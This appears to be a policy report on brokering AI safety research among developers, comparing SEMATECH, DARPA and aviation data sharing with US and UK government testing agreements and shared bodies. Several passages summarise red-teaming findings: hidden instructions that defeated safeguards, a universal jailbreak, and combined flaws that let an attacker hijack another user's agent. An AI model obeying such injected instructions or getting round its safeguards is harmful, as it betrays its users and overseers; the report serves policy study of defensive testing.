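I is the company's own research, S is the total that members pay to SEMATECH, and the 2 reflects the government's matching contribution. The parameter θ is the amount of its own research that a company can replace with one dollar of SEMATECH's. Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1% of their sales. With the government's contribution, SEMATECH can then do research worth 28% of one company's sales. A company that wants the same amount of useful research as before can cut its own by 28θ% of sales. After the 1% fee, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales.

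For a fall of 1.4%, θ has to be 2.4/28, or about 0.09, which means a dollar spent at SEMATECH would have replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. If every member had been duplicating all of SEMATECH's work, a dollar would have replaced $14. So even if Irwin and Klenow are right about duplication, each member would have done little of SEMATECH's work on its own, or could make little use of it.

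The other explanation is that members spent less on research because they were competing less hard, and they might have learned less as a result. Flamm and Wang raise this possibility as an objection to Irwin and Klenow. It is consistent with d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which companies that plan their research together may do less of it when spillovers are small. SEMATECH did not restrict its members' own research, but a company may still have felt less pressure to look for improvements if it knew that its competitors were relying on the same shared work.

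Data on profits and productivity do not show whether companies stopped duplicating research or competed less. Irwin and Klenow found that membership raised profits as a share of sales by about five to seven percentage points, but either change could have had that effect. Productivity would be more informative, since companies that learned less should have improved more slowly, but it varied too much from year to year for Irwin and Klenow to draw a conclusion.

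The $300 million estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies had no direct part in making semiconductors. When they added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, most of the asset-weighted estimates still suggested that members had spent less. But the margins of error were large, and the results depended on which companies and methods they used.

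Flamm and Wang also explain how sharing research could lead companies to do more of it. Suppose two companies each need to do $60 million of preliminary work before spending $50 million on a product that will earn $100 million. Either company would lose $10 million by going ahead alone. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $80 million and makes a $20 million profit, so both go ahead. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $160 million.

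A change in AI developers' safety budgets would be just as hard to interpret. If developers spent less after joining a shared research body, they might have stopped duplicating tests or become complacent. To tell which, someone would have to check whether they still found and fixed dangerous behaviour as well as before.

### DARPA's programme managers

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, oversaw the government's contribution to SEMATECH. Its officials attended board meetings and pressed for better planning, but the companies set the research agenda. In DARPA's own programmes, officials have much more say in what researchers work on and whom they meet.

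In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs (2010) studied DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office between 1992 and 2008. Its programme managers are technical specialists who choose and oversee research projects. They keep in constant touch with researchers and look for ideas emerging in several places at once. When an idea fits a military need, a manager looks for promising people to work on it and introduces groups that have had little contact with each other. A manager may also support several competing approaches to see which works best.

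Because a DARPA manager talks to many groups, he or she may see a problem they share before they do. Workshops then let the groups compare their work directly. Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State* adds that competing researchers used these workshops to share ideas and learn which approaches others had found to be dead ends. DARPA's managers also introduced researchers to investors and to larger companies that could bring a technology to market.

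An AI developer that has spent months on a safeguard that does not work could save its competitors from repeating the effort by sharing that result, usually without revealing much about its products. This would still help its competitors, so a broker might again need to collect something from every developer before passing anything on.

Fuchs thinks that informal habits matter more than DARPA's formal structure. She found that programme managers kept their old ways of working with researchers under Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2009, even though DARPA changed so much in those years that some observers thought its original model was gone. If she is right, a body such as CAISI could survive changes of name and director only if it kept technical staff whom researchers knew and trusted.

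It's hard to tell how much of this depended on money. A slide in Fuchs's talk *The Role of DARPA in Seeding and Encouraging Technology Trajectories* is headed "It's not about the funding", and she argues that people miss much of what DARPA does if they look only at its spending. But the managers who introduced researchers to one another also decided which of them to fund, which gave researchers a strong reason to attend workshops and describe their results. Mazzucato, too, writes that DARPA spread knowledge through its "funding networks".

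Fuchs's study therefore gives good reason to think that DARPA's money would have achieved less without its managers' brokering. It is weaker evidence that the brokering would have worked without the money, because it covers a single office and does not compare it with one where managers brokered without awarding grants. Frontier developers also have far more money than the small research groups that depend on DARPA, so a government grant would give them less reason to cooperate. A broker would have to offer something they could not buy, such as knowledge of classified threats or of what their competitors had learned.

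### Sharing safety data in aviation

Aviation is a closer parallel, because American airlines share information to prevent accidents. After two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, a White House commission called on government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) took on this goal. Its members include airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots' unions and the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It has two chairs, one from government and one from industry.

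CAST began by studying particular types of accident, such as those in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Its experts worked out what had gone wrong in each and what might have prevented it. They then scored remedies by how much risk each would remove and how practical it would be. The members jointly chose which remedies to adopt and agreed who would carry them out. Some remedies involved new equipment, while others changed training or procedures.

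Choosing remedies jointly probably lets pilots and engineers object to an impractical idea before anyone spends money on it, and makes airlines more likely to adopt the remedies without being forced. The FAA could still make a remedy compulsory, so airlines knew that refusing might lead to a rule they liked less.

As fatal accidents became rarer, the FAA and the industry had fewer to learn from. In 2007 they started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) to look for signs of danger in ordinary flights. Airlines supply flight-recorder data and reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, operates the programme and analyses this material together with government data such as radar tracks.

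The airlines' data are de-identified, meaning that details that could reveal the people or company involved, such as the names of the crew and the airline, have been removed. An airline can compare its pilots' rate of unstable landing approaches with the industry average, but it cannot look up a particular competitor's rate. MITRE's role matters because it neither competes with the airlines nor regulates them.

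Pilots would be reluctant to admit mistakes if the FAA used their reports to punish them. Under the usual reporting scheme, representatives of the airline, the FAA and often the pilots' union review each report and decide together what to do. A pilot who makes an honest mistake may need more training but normally keeps their licence. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate disregard for safety, or false reports. Similar limits apply to the FAA's use of flight recorder data.

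These protections may also weaken oversight. In 2013 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA's safety inspectors had limited access to ASIAS. Inspectors with fuller access might have overseen airlines better, but the airlines might have shared less. A government body that both brokers AI research and advises on regulation would face the same trade-off.

The FAA credits CAST with helping to reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But over the same period, airlines also bought newer aircraft, and the FAA required many aircraft to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. No similar group of American airlines stayed outside CAST, so there is no comparison to show what would have happened without it. ASIAS can have contributed little to the improvement because it started only in 2007.

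Fatal accidents are also so rare that luck has a large effect on the figures. A country that averages one fatal airline accident every two years has about an 8% chance of going five years without one, even if nothing has become safer. Analysts therefore also look at less serious events, but they have to assume that fewer of these will lead to fewer deaths.

Sharing data does not ensure that anyone acts on it, either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The government already had data that could have revealed the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board later found more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically.

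### What is different about AI

Chipmakers and airlines could usually agree on what counted as progress. One of SEMATECH's early goals was to narrow the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, which any member could measure. Airlines can count accidents per flight, and investigators have decades of experience in finding their causes. AI safety has no comparable measure. A developer whose model behaves well in a test may not know whether it will behave well elsewhere, and the official American definition of a "control incident" dates only from October 2026.

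Shared definitions and tests seem a better place to start than joint remedies. CAST could rank remedies because it knew how aircraft had crashed. Developers ranking remedies for the most serious AI risks would have to rely much more on theory and small experiments. DARPA's approach may suit this stage better, since its programme managers support several uncertain ideas at once and compare the results.

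SEMATECH offers little guidance on long-term research among rivals. About 80% of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. A research proposal listed by Grantome, a database of grants, criticizes SEMATECH as a model for this short-term focus and for mostly supporting work between chipmakers and their suppliers. Understanding why an AI model behaves as it does could take much longer, and competitors would have to study the problem together.

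Because there are few frontier developers, a broker can bring them together more easily but will struggle to keep their reports anonymous. ASIAS includes dozens of airlines, so it can conceal which one a report came from. If a broker passes on an anonymous report from one of five AI developers, each of the others knows it came from one of four companies. A detail about the model or its tools may be enough to identify which one.

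Averages can also reveal a lot. Suppose five developers report 4, 6, 5, 3 and 12 incidents, and the broker publishes the average of 6. The developer with 4 incidents can work out that the other four had 26 between them. If only two developers took part, each could calculate the other's exact number. A broker can reveal less by removing more detail from a warning, which makes it less useful, or by waiting until several developers have reported the same problem, which delays it.

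AI safety data can also reveal more about a company's products than aviation safety data do. Airlines compete mainly on fares, routes and service, and a competitor would learn little about these from a report on a badly flown landing. A detailed report about an AI agent might reveal what an unreleased model can do, how its developer trained it, or which tools it uses. In this respect, AI developers are more like SEMATECH's members, who would not share the manufacturing methods they competed on.

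Those chipmakers cooperated on the equipment they all bought. AI developers might similarly cooperate on software for monitoring agents or isolating them during tests, as long as they use it without selling it. The Fulcrum's *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership* goes further and calls for a SEMATECH for AI that would study new kinds of AI as well as ways to test it. Developers would probably find it easier to cooperate on the tests than on new kinds of AI.

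## How do government testing agreements with developers work?

The American and British governments test frontier models under agreements that each involve one government body and one developer. The developer gives the testers access to a model, often before its public release, and the testers report their findings to the developer. A government with several of these agreements knows the weaknesses of several competing products, so it is well placed to help the companies learn from one another. It is much harder to establish whether a government provides this help than whether it tests the companies' models.

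### Following one model

A developer that has an agreement with CAISI can give it a new model weeks before release. The agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced three of them in May 2026.

Testers without an agreement have access to much less information. New York State launched a testing programme in 2026 with more than 80 scientists, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. They therefore cannot find flaws in a model in time for the developer to fix them before release.

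Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. If the ordinary version refuses to help with a cyber-attack, testers learn that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. The government needs to know this because users may later find a way around the safeguards, or someone may steal the model and remove them.

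Testers can also try to defeat a developer's safeguards. These often include classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. An outsider may see only that something blocked a request, but a tester who knows how the system works can tell which part blocked it and focus on what that part is likely to miss.

Specialists from other government agencies can take part in testing through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, so these specialists can draw on secret information.

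CAISI then reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer could release the model without fixing anything. The developer may describe the government's findings in its system card, a document that developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and test results. CAISI also published some assessments until the administration stopped it in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

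### From two developers to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

In May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. A government spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

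Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. Meta was not among the five participants, so this is true only if Meta doesn't count as a major frontier developer.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, including some of unreleased models. The figure shows that the agreements led to regular work, but it gives little indication of how thorough the work was, because NIST did not give the number of different models or the time spent on each.

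NIST says the new agreements also help the government understand what AI can do and the state of international competition in AI, a purpose that has little to do with making a developer's products safer. The developer therefore supplies intelligence about its industry as well as receiving a service. This may make an agreement more valuable to officials who care little about safety research, and so help it survive a change of government.

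UK AISI has parallel arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies gave its researchers private software tools and details of how their safeguards worked, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The researchers include specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail and how to prevent it. UK AISI says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

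The British and American bodies have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. British testers may therefore share a weakness they find in an OpenAI model with American officials, but Anthropic and Google would not learn of it as a result.

### What the testers found in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the US and UK governments. The companies had given government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) on 12 September, and CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarised both companies' accounts.

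American testers found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that could have let a skilled attacker take control of another user's AI agent. OpenAI's engineers initially thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker because of other protections. But when researchers combined them with a known method of hijacking agents, the attack worked about half the time.

Developers in a brokered scheme would have to decide which findings to share, and OpenAI might not have reported either weakness if the scheme asked only for serious ones. A broker that collected apparently harmless flaws from several companies might notice combinations that no single company would see, though it would need skilled staff to sort through many trivial reports.

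From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested whether the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would stop people from using the models to cause biological harm. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the models it used to monitor for danger.

Government testers found several ways to get around Anthropic's safeguards by hiding malicious instructions in material the model was reading. They also found a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) that Anthropic's usual detection tools could miss. Anthropic considered this jailbreak so serious that it redesigned its safeguards instead of trying to patch them. The company concluded that deeper access could help government testers find more sophisticated flaws.

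That is good evidence that outside testers can find what a developer's own staff have missed. The companies chose what to publish, but admitting that their engineers dismissed a serious flaw, or that they had to rebuild their safeguards, does not obviously promote them. NIST (2025) also said that CAISI's research and evaluations with UK AISI had led to "concrete security improvements", but it cited the companies' own accounts, so its statement adds little independent confirmation.

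It is less clear how much safer the testing made the products. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that commercial models had become harder to jailbreak with each new release. But developers were also improving their safeguards for other reasons. Measuring the effect of government testing would require comparing similar models with and without it, and developers have little reason to leave a model untested for the comparison.

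### Do other developers learn anything?

Some of what governments learn from testing does reach other developers, mostly through publication. For example, any competitor could read in the September 2025 accounts that a supposedly useless flaw had become dangerous when combined with another technique, and that patching had not been enough to fix a universal jailbreak. It could then check its own models for similar problems.

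Governments also publish guidance. In October 2026, UK AISI released technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). NIST published its guidance on control incidents the same month. Any developer can use these documents, even without an agreement. Guidance can draw on what testers have seen at several companies without naming them, but a general recommendation may leave out details that would help an engineer find a particular flaw.

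CAISI has also worked on shared methods. In March 2026 it partnered with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods could let a developer test its model on sensitive material without handing that material over. CAISI has also started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Common standards would help developers compare results, but they do not reveal what testers found at any one company.

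CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. American companies could use it to learn how a competitor's models performed. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need confidential access and had fewer secrets to protect. It can probably write more freely about developers that cooperate with it less.

Testers may also use what they learn from one company's model when testing another's, without telling anyone what they learned. Suppose a government researcher discovers that a certain kind of hidden instruction defeats one company's safeguards. The next time they test a competitor's model, they will probably try something similar. If it works, the competitor learns about its own flaw without needing to know where the idea came from.

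This seems likely, because the same two institutes tested both OpenAI and Anthropic and found that hidden instructions could cause trouble at both. But the published accounts do not say whether a discovery at one company led to the discovery at the other. Attackers and researchers already knew about this general type of attack, so the testers could easily have tried it on each model independently.

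A stronger form of brokerage would be for CAISI to privately warn every developer about a new jailbreak before attackers discover it. The announcements from NIST and UK AISI describe no such case, and neither does CyberScoop's summary of the companies' accounts. NIST says its agreements "support information-sharing", but does not say whether this means between developers, between agencies, or only between each developer and CAISI.

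The TRAINS Taskforce spreads knowledge within the government, which can help energy or defence experts improve their tests. But a developer benefits only if those experts later test its model or someone tells the developer what they learned.

Without published figures, outsiders can only assume that CAISI sends such warnings regularly. Officials may well send them and have good reasons to keep their content secret. But CAISI could publish how many it sent, how many developers received them and how many found the same problem in their own models. It could group several months together to protect the companies' anonymity.

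The agreements would have to allow this sharing as well. A developer might reject a rule that let officials decide case by case, but accept one that let CAISI share a method of attack after a fixed period, as long as CAISI removed details of the model and its training. NIST's announcement sets out neither kind of rule, so a developer could not tell from it which of its findings might reach competitors.

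### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave national security agencies a larger role in testing and set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how that process works.

A small group of national security officials develops a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, makes the final decision on which models qualify.

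Participating developers are then supposed to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". These partners are companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. They receive the model before the public does, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems that others might soon exploit with it.

The White House finalized its voluntary framework for hacking tests in August but did not disclose the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CAISI has a role in the framework, but outsiders cannot see how its work fits with the NSA's.

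The table compares the three arrangements.

| | CAISI agreements | UK AISI agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A unit of the Commerce Department | A unit of the British science ministry | National security agencies, with the NSA director deciding which models qualify |
| Main subject | National security risks | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Hacking ability |
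| Access | Before and after release | At various stages of development | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the public can see | No new model assessments since June 2026 | Technical guidance, and some findings in developers' system cards | Neither the benchmark nor the threshold |

Keeping the tests secret has some advantages. Developers cannot train a model to do well on questions they have never seen, and attackers cannot use the benchmark as a guide to what is possible. If officials run the same tests on every covered model, they can also compare competing developers without showing any of them the others' results.

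Secrecy makes the findings harder to share. A developer's engineers may need security clearances to learn why the government considers their model dangerous, and they could not discuss the reasons with engineers elsewhere who lacked clearance. Outside researchers cannot check whether a secret benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. It adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposes that NIST publish those criteria and that federally funded research centres serve as independent assessors. One candidate is a centre run by MITRE, which also operates the aviation industry's data-sharing programme.

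Such centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts, which would limit the delay from adding another step. They also do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they would be less independent of the government, because the Department of Defense would choose them under the proposal, and the NSA is part of that department.

### Money and authority

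A government loan raised CAISI's funding for 2026 to about $15 million, 50% more than its regular budget. Even so, UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

This gap may affect what testers find. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer because it has fewer people looking. Some of its findings may also have been classified, or the companies may have chosen to leave them out. The 2025 accounts show that CAISI could find serious flaws, so the later system cards are weak evidence that it no longer can.

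Even with more money, CAISI would face technical problems. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave. In his example, older methods check only whether an agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Checking every step takes more work, especially for an agent that runs for days.

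CAISI also has little authority, since neither developers nor other government agencies have to follow its advice. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led Anthropic to take them offline. Other officials later pressed the department to let Anthropic restore access. CAISI is part of the department and seems to have tested the models days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders had more influence.

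Developers might be reassured that CAISI's tests apparently did not cause the government to block a model, since companies that feared that outcome would be less willing to show testers their worst flaws. But they would also learn that a good relationship with CAISI does not protect them from other officials. That makes the agreement less valuable to them, and CAISI has few other benefits to offer.

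The government's plans for outside auditors make CAISI's role even less clear. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that companies that signed the September 2026 accord have also agreed that an independent committee will meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance. Some have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to that of staff. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role would be left for government testers.

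Government testers would still have classified knowledge that most private auditors lack, and they could compare several companies without depending on any of them for fees. Both advantages matter more for brokering research than for auditing a single firm, since an auditor may learn a lot about its client but have no right to tell anyone else.

### Fragile but growing

When the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Axios reported that people had expected the institute to shift from safety to speeding up AI development.

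CAISI kept testing models for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons, so Tom's Hardware considers its main function largely unchanged. However, the 2024 agreements covered safety assessments and research into reducing risks, while the 2026 announcement is mostly about national security. CAISI may now give less attention to dangers outside national security, such as models that encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves, even if these dangers affect every developer.

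Critics say a testing body inside government is too exposed to politics. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so officials can change its work without asking Congress. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April 2026 partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where he had worked. In May, the Commerce Department took down without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

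The White House then moved closer to running the centre itself. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, AP cited two former government officials who said CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

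Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but changing or suppressing findings would do lasting damage to a broker, because developers have less reason to report a flaw honestly if they think politics will decide what happens to the report.

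Despite all this, CAISI's programme grew from two participating developers to five. CAISI also agreed to classified testing and kept evaluating models after many people expected it to stop. Anthropic kept its agreement even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that the companies see some value in the testing.

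Developers may also value these agreements as an alternative to stricter measures. The May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. This fits the suggestion by Araujo and colleagues that companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher measures if they refuse. If so, some of the growth in agreements may be due to the threat of regulation and could reverse if that threat faded.

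More developers now share information with the government than in 2024, but soon after the number of agreements grew, CAISI began publishing much less about what it finds. For research that depends on developers learning from one another, the drop in publication could matter more than the new agreements.

Congress has considered strengthening CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study on whether to move it out of NIST, according to Transformer. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Neither had become law by the summer of 2026. Writing CAISI's role into law would make it harder for an administration to shut the centre down or quietly change its work. For CAISI to pass findings from one developer to another, lawmakers would also need to make that part of its job and protect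 the companies whose findings it shared.

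## Which research bodies have governments set up for developers to share?

A testing agreement connects one developer to one government, but governments have also set up bodies with many members, where developers could in principle learn directly from one another. The largest is the NIST AI Consortium, originally called the AI Safety Institute Consortium.

In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to apply, and it received more than 600 letters of interest before the launch in February 2024. NIST's first list of members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not xAI. It also included Bank of America, the Cleveland Clinic, the New York Public Library and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. Members this varied can share a lot about how people use AI, but only a handful of them had trained a frontier model and so could have had findings about one to exchange.

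### What members agree to

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. This makes the consortium one of the purest examples of brokerage, since members have to bring their own expertise, data, models or products.

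According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member must name every employee who contributes, even informally, and no one new can start until NIST has completed an amendment to the agreement. If a finding leaked, NIST would at least know who could have seen it. But the rule could delay the response to an emergency, because the engineer who understands a newly discovered flaw may not be on the list.

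NIST also limits what members can say about the consortium. They may publish one prescribed statement, which describes the consortium's purpose and explains that NIST does not endorse products. They may repost NIST's announcements, but they need NIST's clearance for any opinion article. NIST probably wants to stop companies from using membership as a seal of approval. But the rules also prevent a developer that found the meetings useless from saying so publicly without permission.

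### What the consortium has produced

Members met in person for the first time in December 2024, ten months after the launch. By then, more than 290 members were working on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content such as AI-made images, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and model safety and security.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that members presented. One was a template for organisations to share how they manage the risks of generative AI. Another was research into better ways to test whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The third was an assessment of protections against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service. Rivals could discuss all three without revealing how they train their models. But NIST reports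 hardly any of the findings, so it is hard to tell whether a frontier developer learned anything new.

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that the consortium's activities had been unclear because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The account of the December 2024 meeting is a partial exception. NIST had promised at the launch that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but it now offers the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members.

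When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, it also widened its purpose to include AI innovation and the adoption of American AI. The six new task groups have these jobs:

- drafting standards for testing AI systems, which then go to private standards bodies;
- building tools to assess AI's risks and impacts, for use in a NIST assessment programme;
- finding the main gaps in the science of evaluation;
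- studying false information, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks in language models that intelligence analysts might use, together with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm;
- writing templates for documenting data, models and tests;
- sharing ways to evaluate models for chemical and biological risks.

The chemical and biological group, which NIST kept from the original consortium, deals most closely with the severe risks that developers have most reason to study together. Red-teaming and model security no longer have their own groups, although the work with IARPA overlaps with them.

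NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests they had slowed or stopped. By October it had reworded the consortium's aim again, from measuring AI to measuring "super intelligence". Developers may hesitate to lend good researchers to a body that has changed its stated purpose twice in under three years.

NIST can also share methods without going through the consortium. On 24 November 2026 its AI centre, which it now abbreviates to CAISSI, asked for public comments on a draft titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Any developer can read the draft and comment on it. For general methods like these, a public document may do most of what a consortium could.

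### Why size makes secrecy harder

A warning about a flaw that no one has fixed is a different matter. Suppose each organisation that receives the warning has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The chance of the warning leaking is about 2.5% with five developers and 75% with 280 members. Even if each member had only a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance for all 280 would be 24%. Organisations vary considerably in how careful they are, but most of the consortium's members could do nothing useful with the warning anyway.

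NIST has kept the option of giving sensitive work to a small group instead. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), which summarises the official notice, any research related to national security would take place in separate groups. NIST would decide who could join them, impose extra security rules, and set the requirements for classified work after the launch.

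CAISI already has agreements with five frontier developers and could use them to form a small group with a few government testers, which could probably keep secrets. The wider consortium would add little to such a group beyond a ready-made contract. Its size is more useful for standards, because a format that hundreds of organisations have helped to write is more likely to be widely adopted.

### The international network's joint tests

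Governments have a shared body of their own, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to UK AISI (2026), its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In joint testing exercises, institutes from several countries test the same models and compare both their methods and their results.

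| Exercise | Subject | Models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented facts, and performance in several languages | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Whether safeguards hold in ten languages | Two open-weight models |
| July 2025 | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | A mix of open-weight and closed models |

Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run. For the February 2025 exercise, the testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm.

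The testers also had trouble with marking, because they used another AI model to judge many of the answers and its judgements did not always match those of human reviewers. If an AI marker wrongly marks a refusal in Telugu as a dangerous answer, a developer may spend weeks fixing a flaw that does not exist. The testers concluded that they needed translations that suited each culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers, and more checks on the prompts they gave to AI markers.

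In the July 2025 exercise, the institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in how well the models scored. Small choices in test design matter more with agents than with chatbots. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice system on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20%, while one who allows three and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Both would be right, but someone who compared the two reports without knowing how many attempts each tester allowed might think the model had become much more dangerous.

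Agreeing on such details helps developers, who otherwise have to satisfy institutes that measure the same thing in different ways. But developers seem to have had little part in the work. Every participant that UK AISI names in the July exercise represents a government or the European Commission. The same is true of the February exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers can run open-weight models without asking the developer, so a company may have supplied a model just by publishing it.

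The United States does not appear in either list, but the lists may be incomplete, since Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* says that ten countries took part. If the United States did not take part, the exercises went ahead without the institute that has testing agreements with five frontier developers.

The network would also be an awkward place to share a developer's confidential findings. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). A developer that showed British testers a weakness might not want a regulator elsewhere to learn of it.

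At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American consortium also dropped from its name a few months later. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the group's mandate changed along with its name. A focus on measurement may help keep governments in the network even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they can still agree on how to run a test.

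### Pooling money for outside researchers

UK AISI's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, combines brokering with funding. It began with £15 million for research into alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, charitable funders, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing credits. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. By then the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

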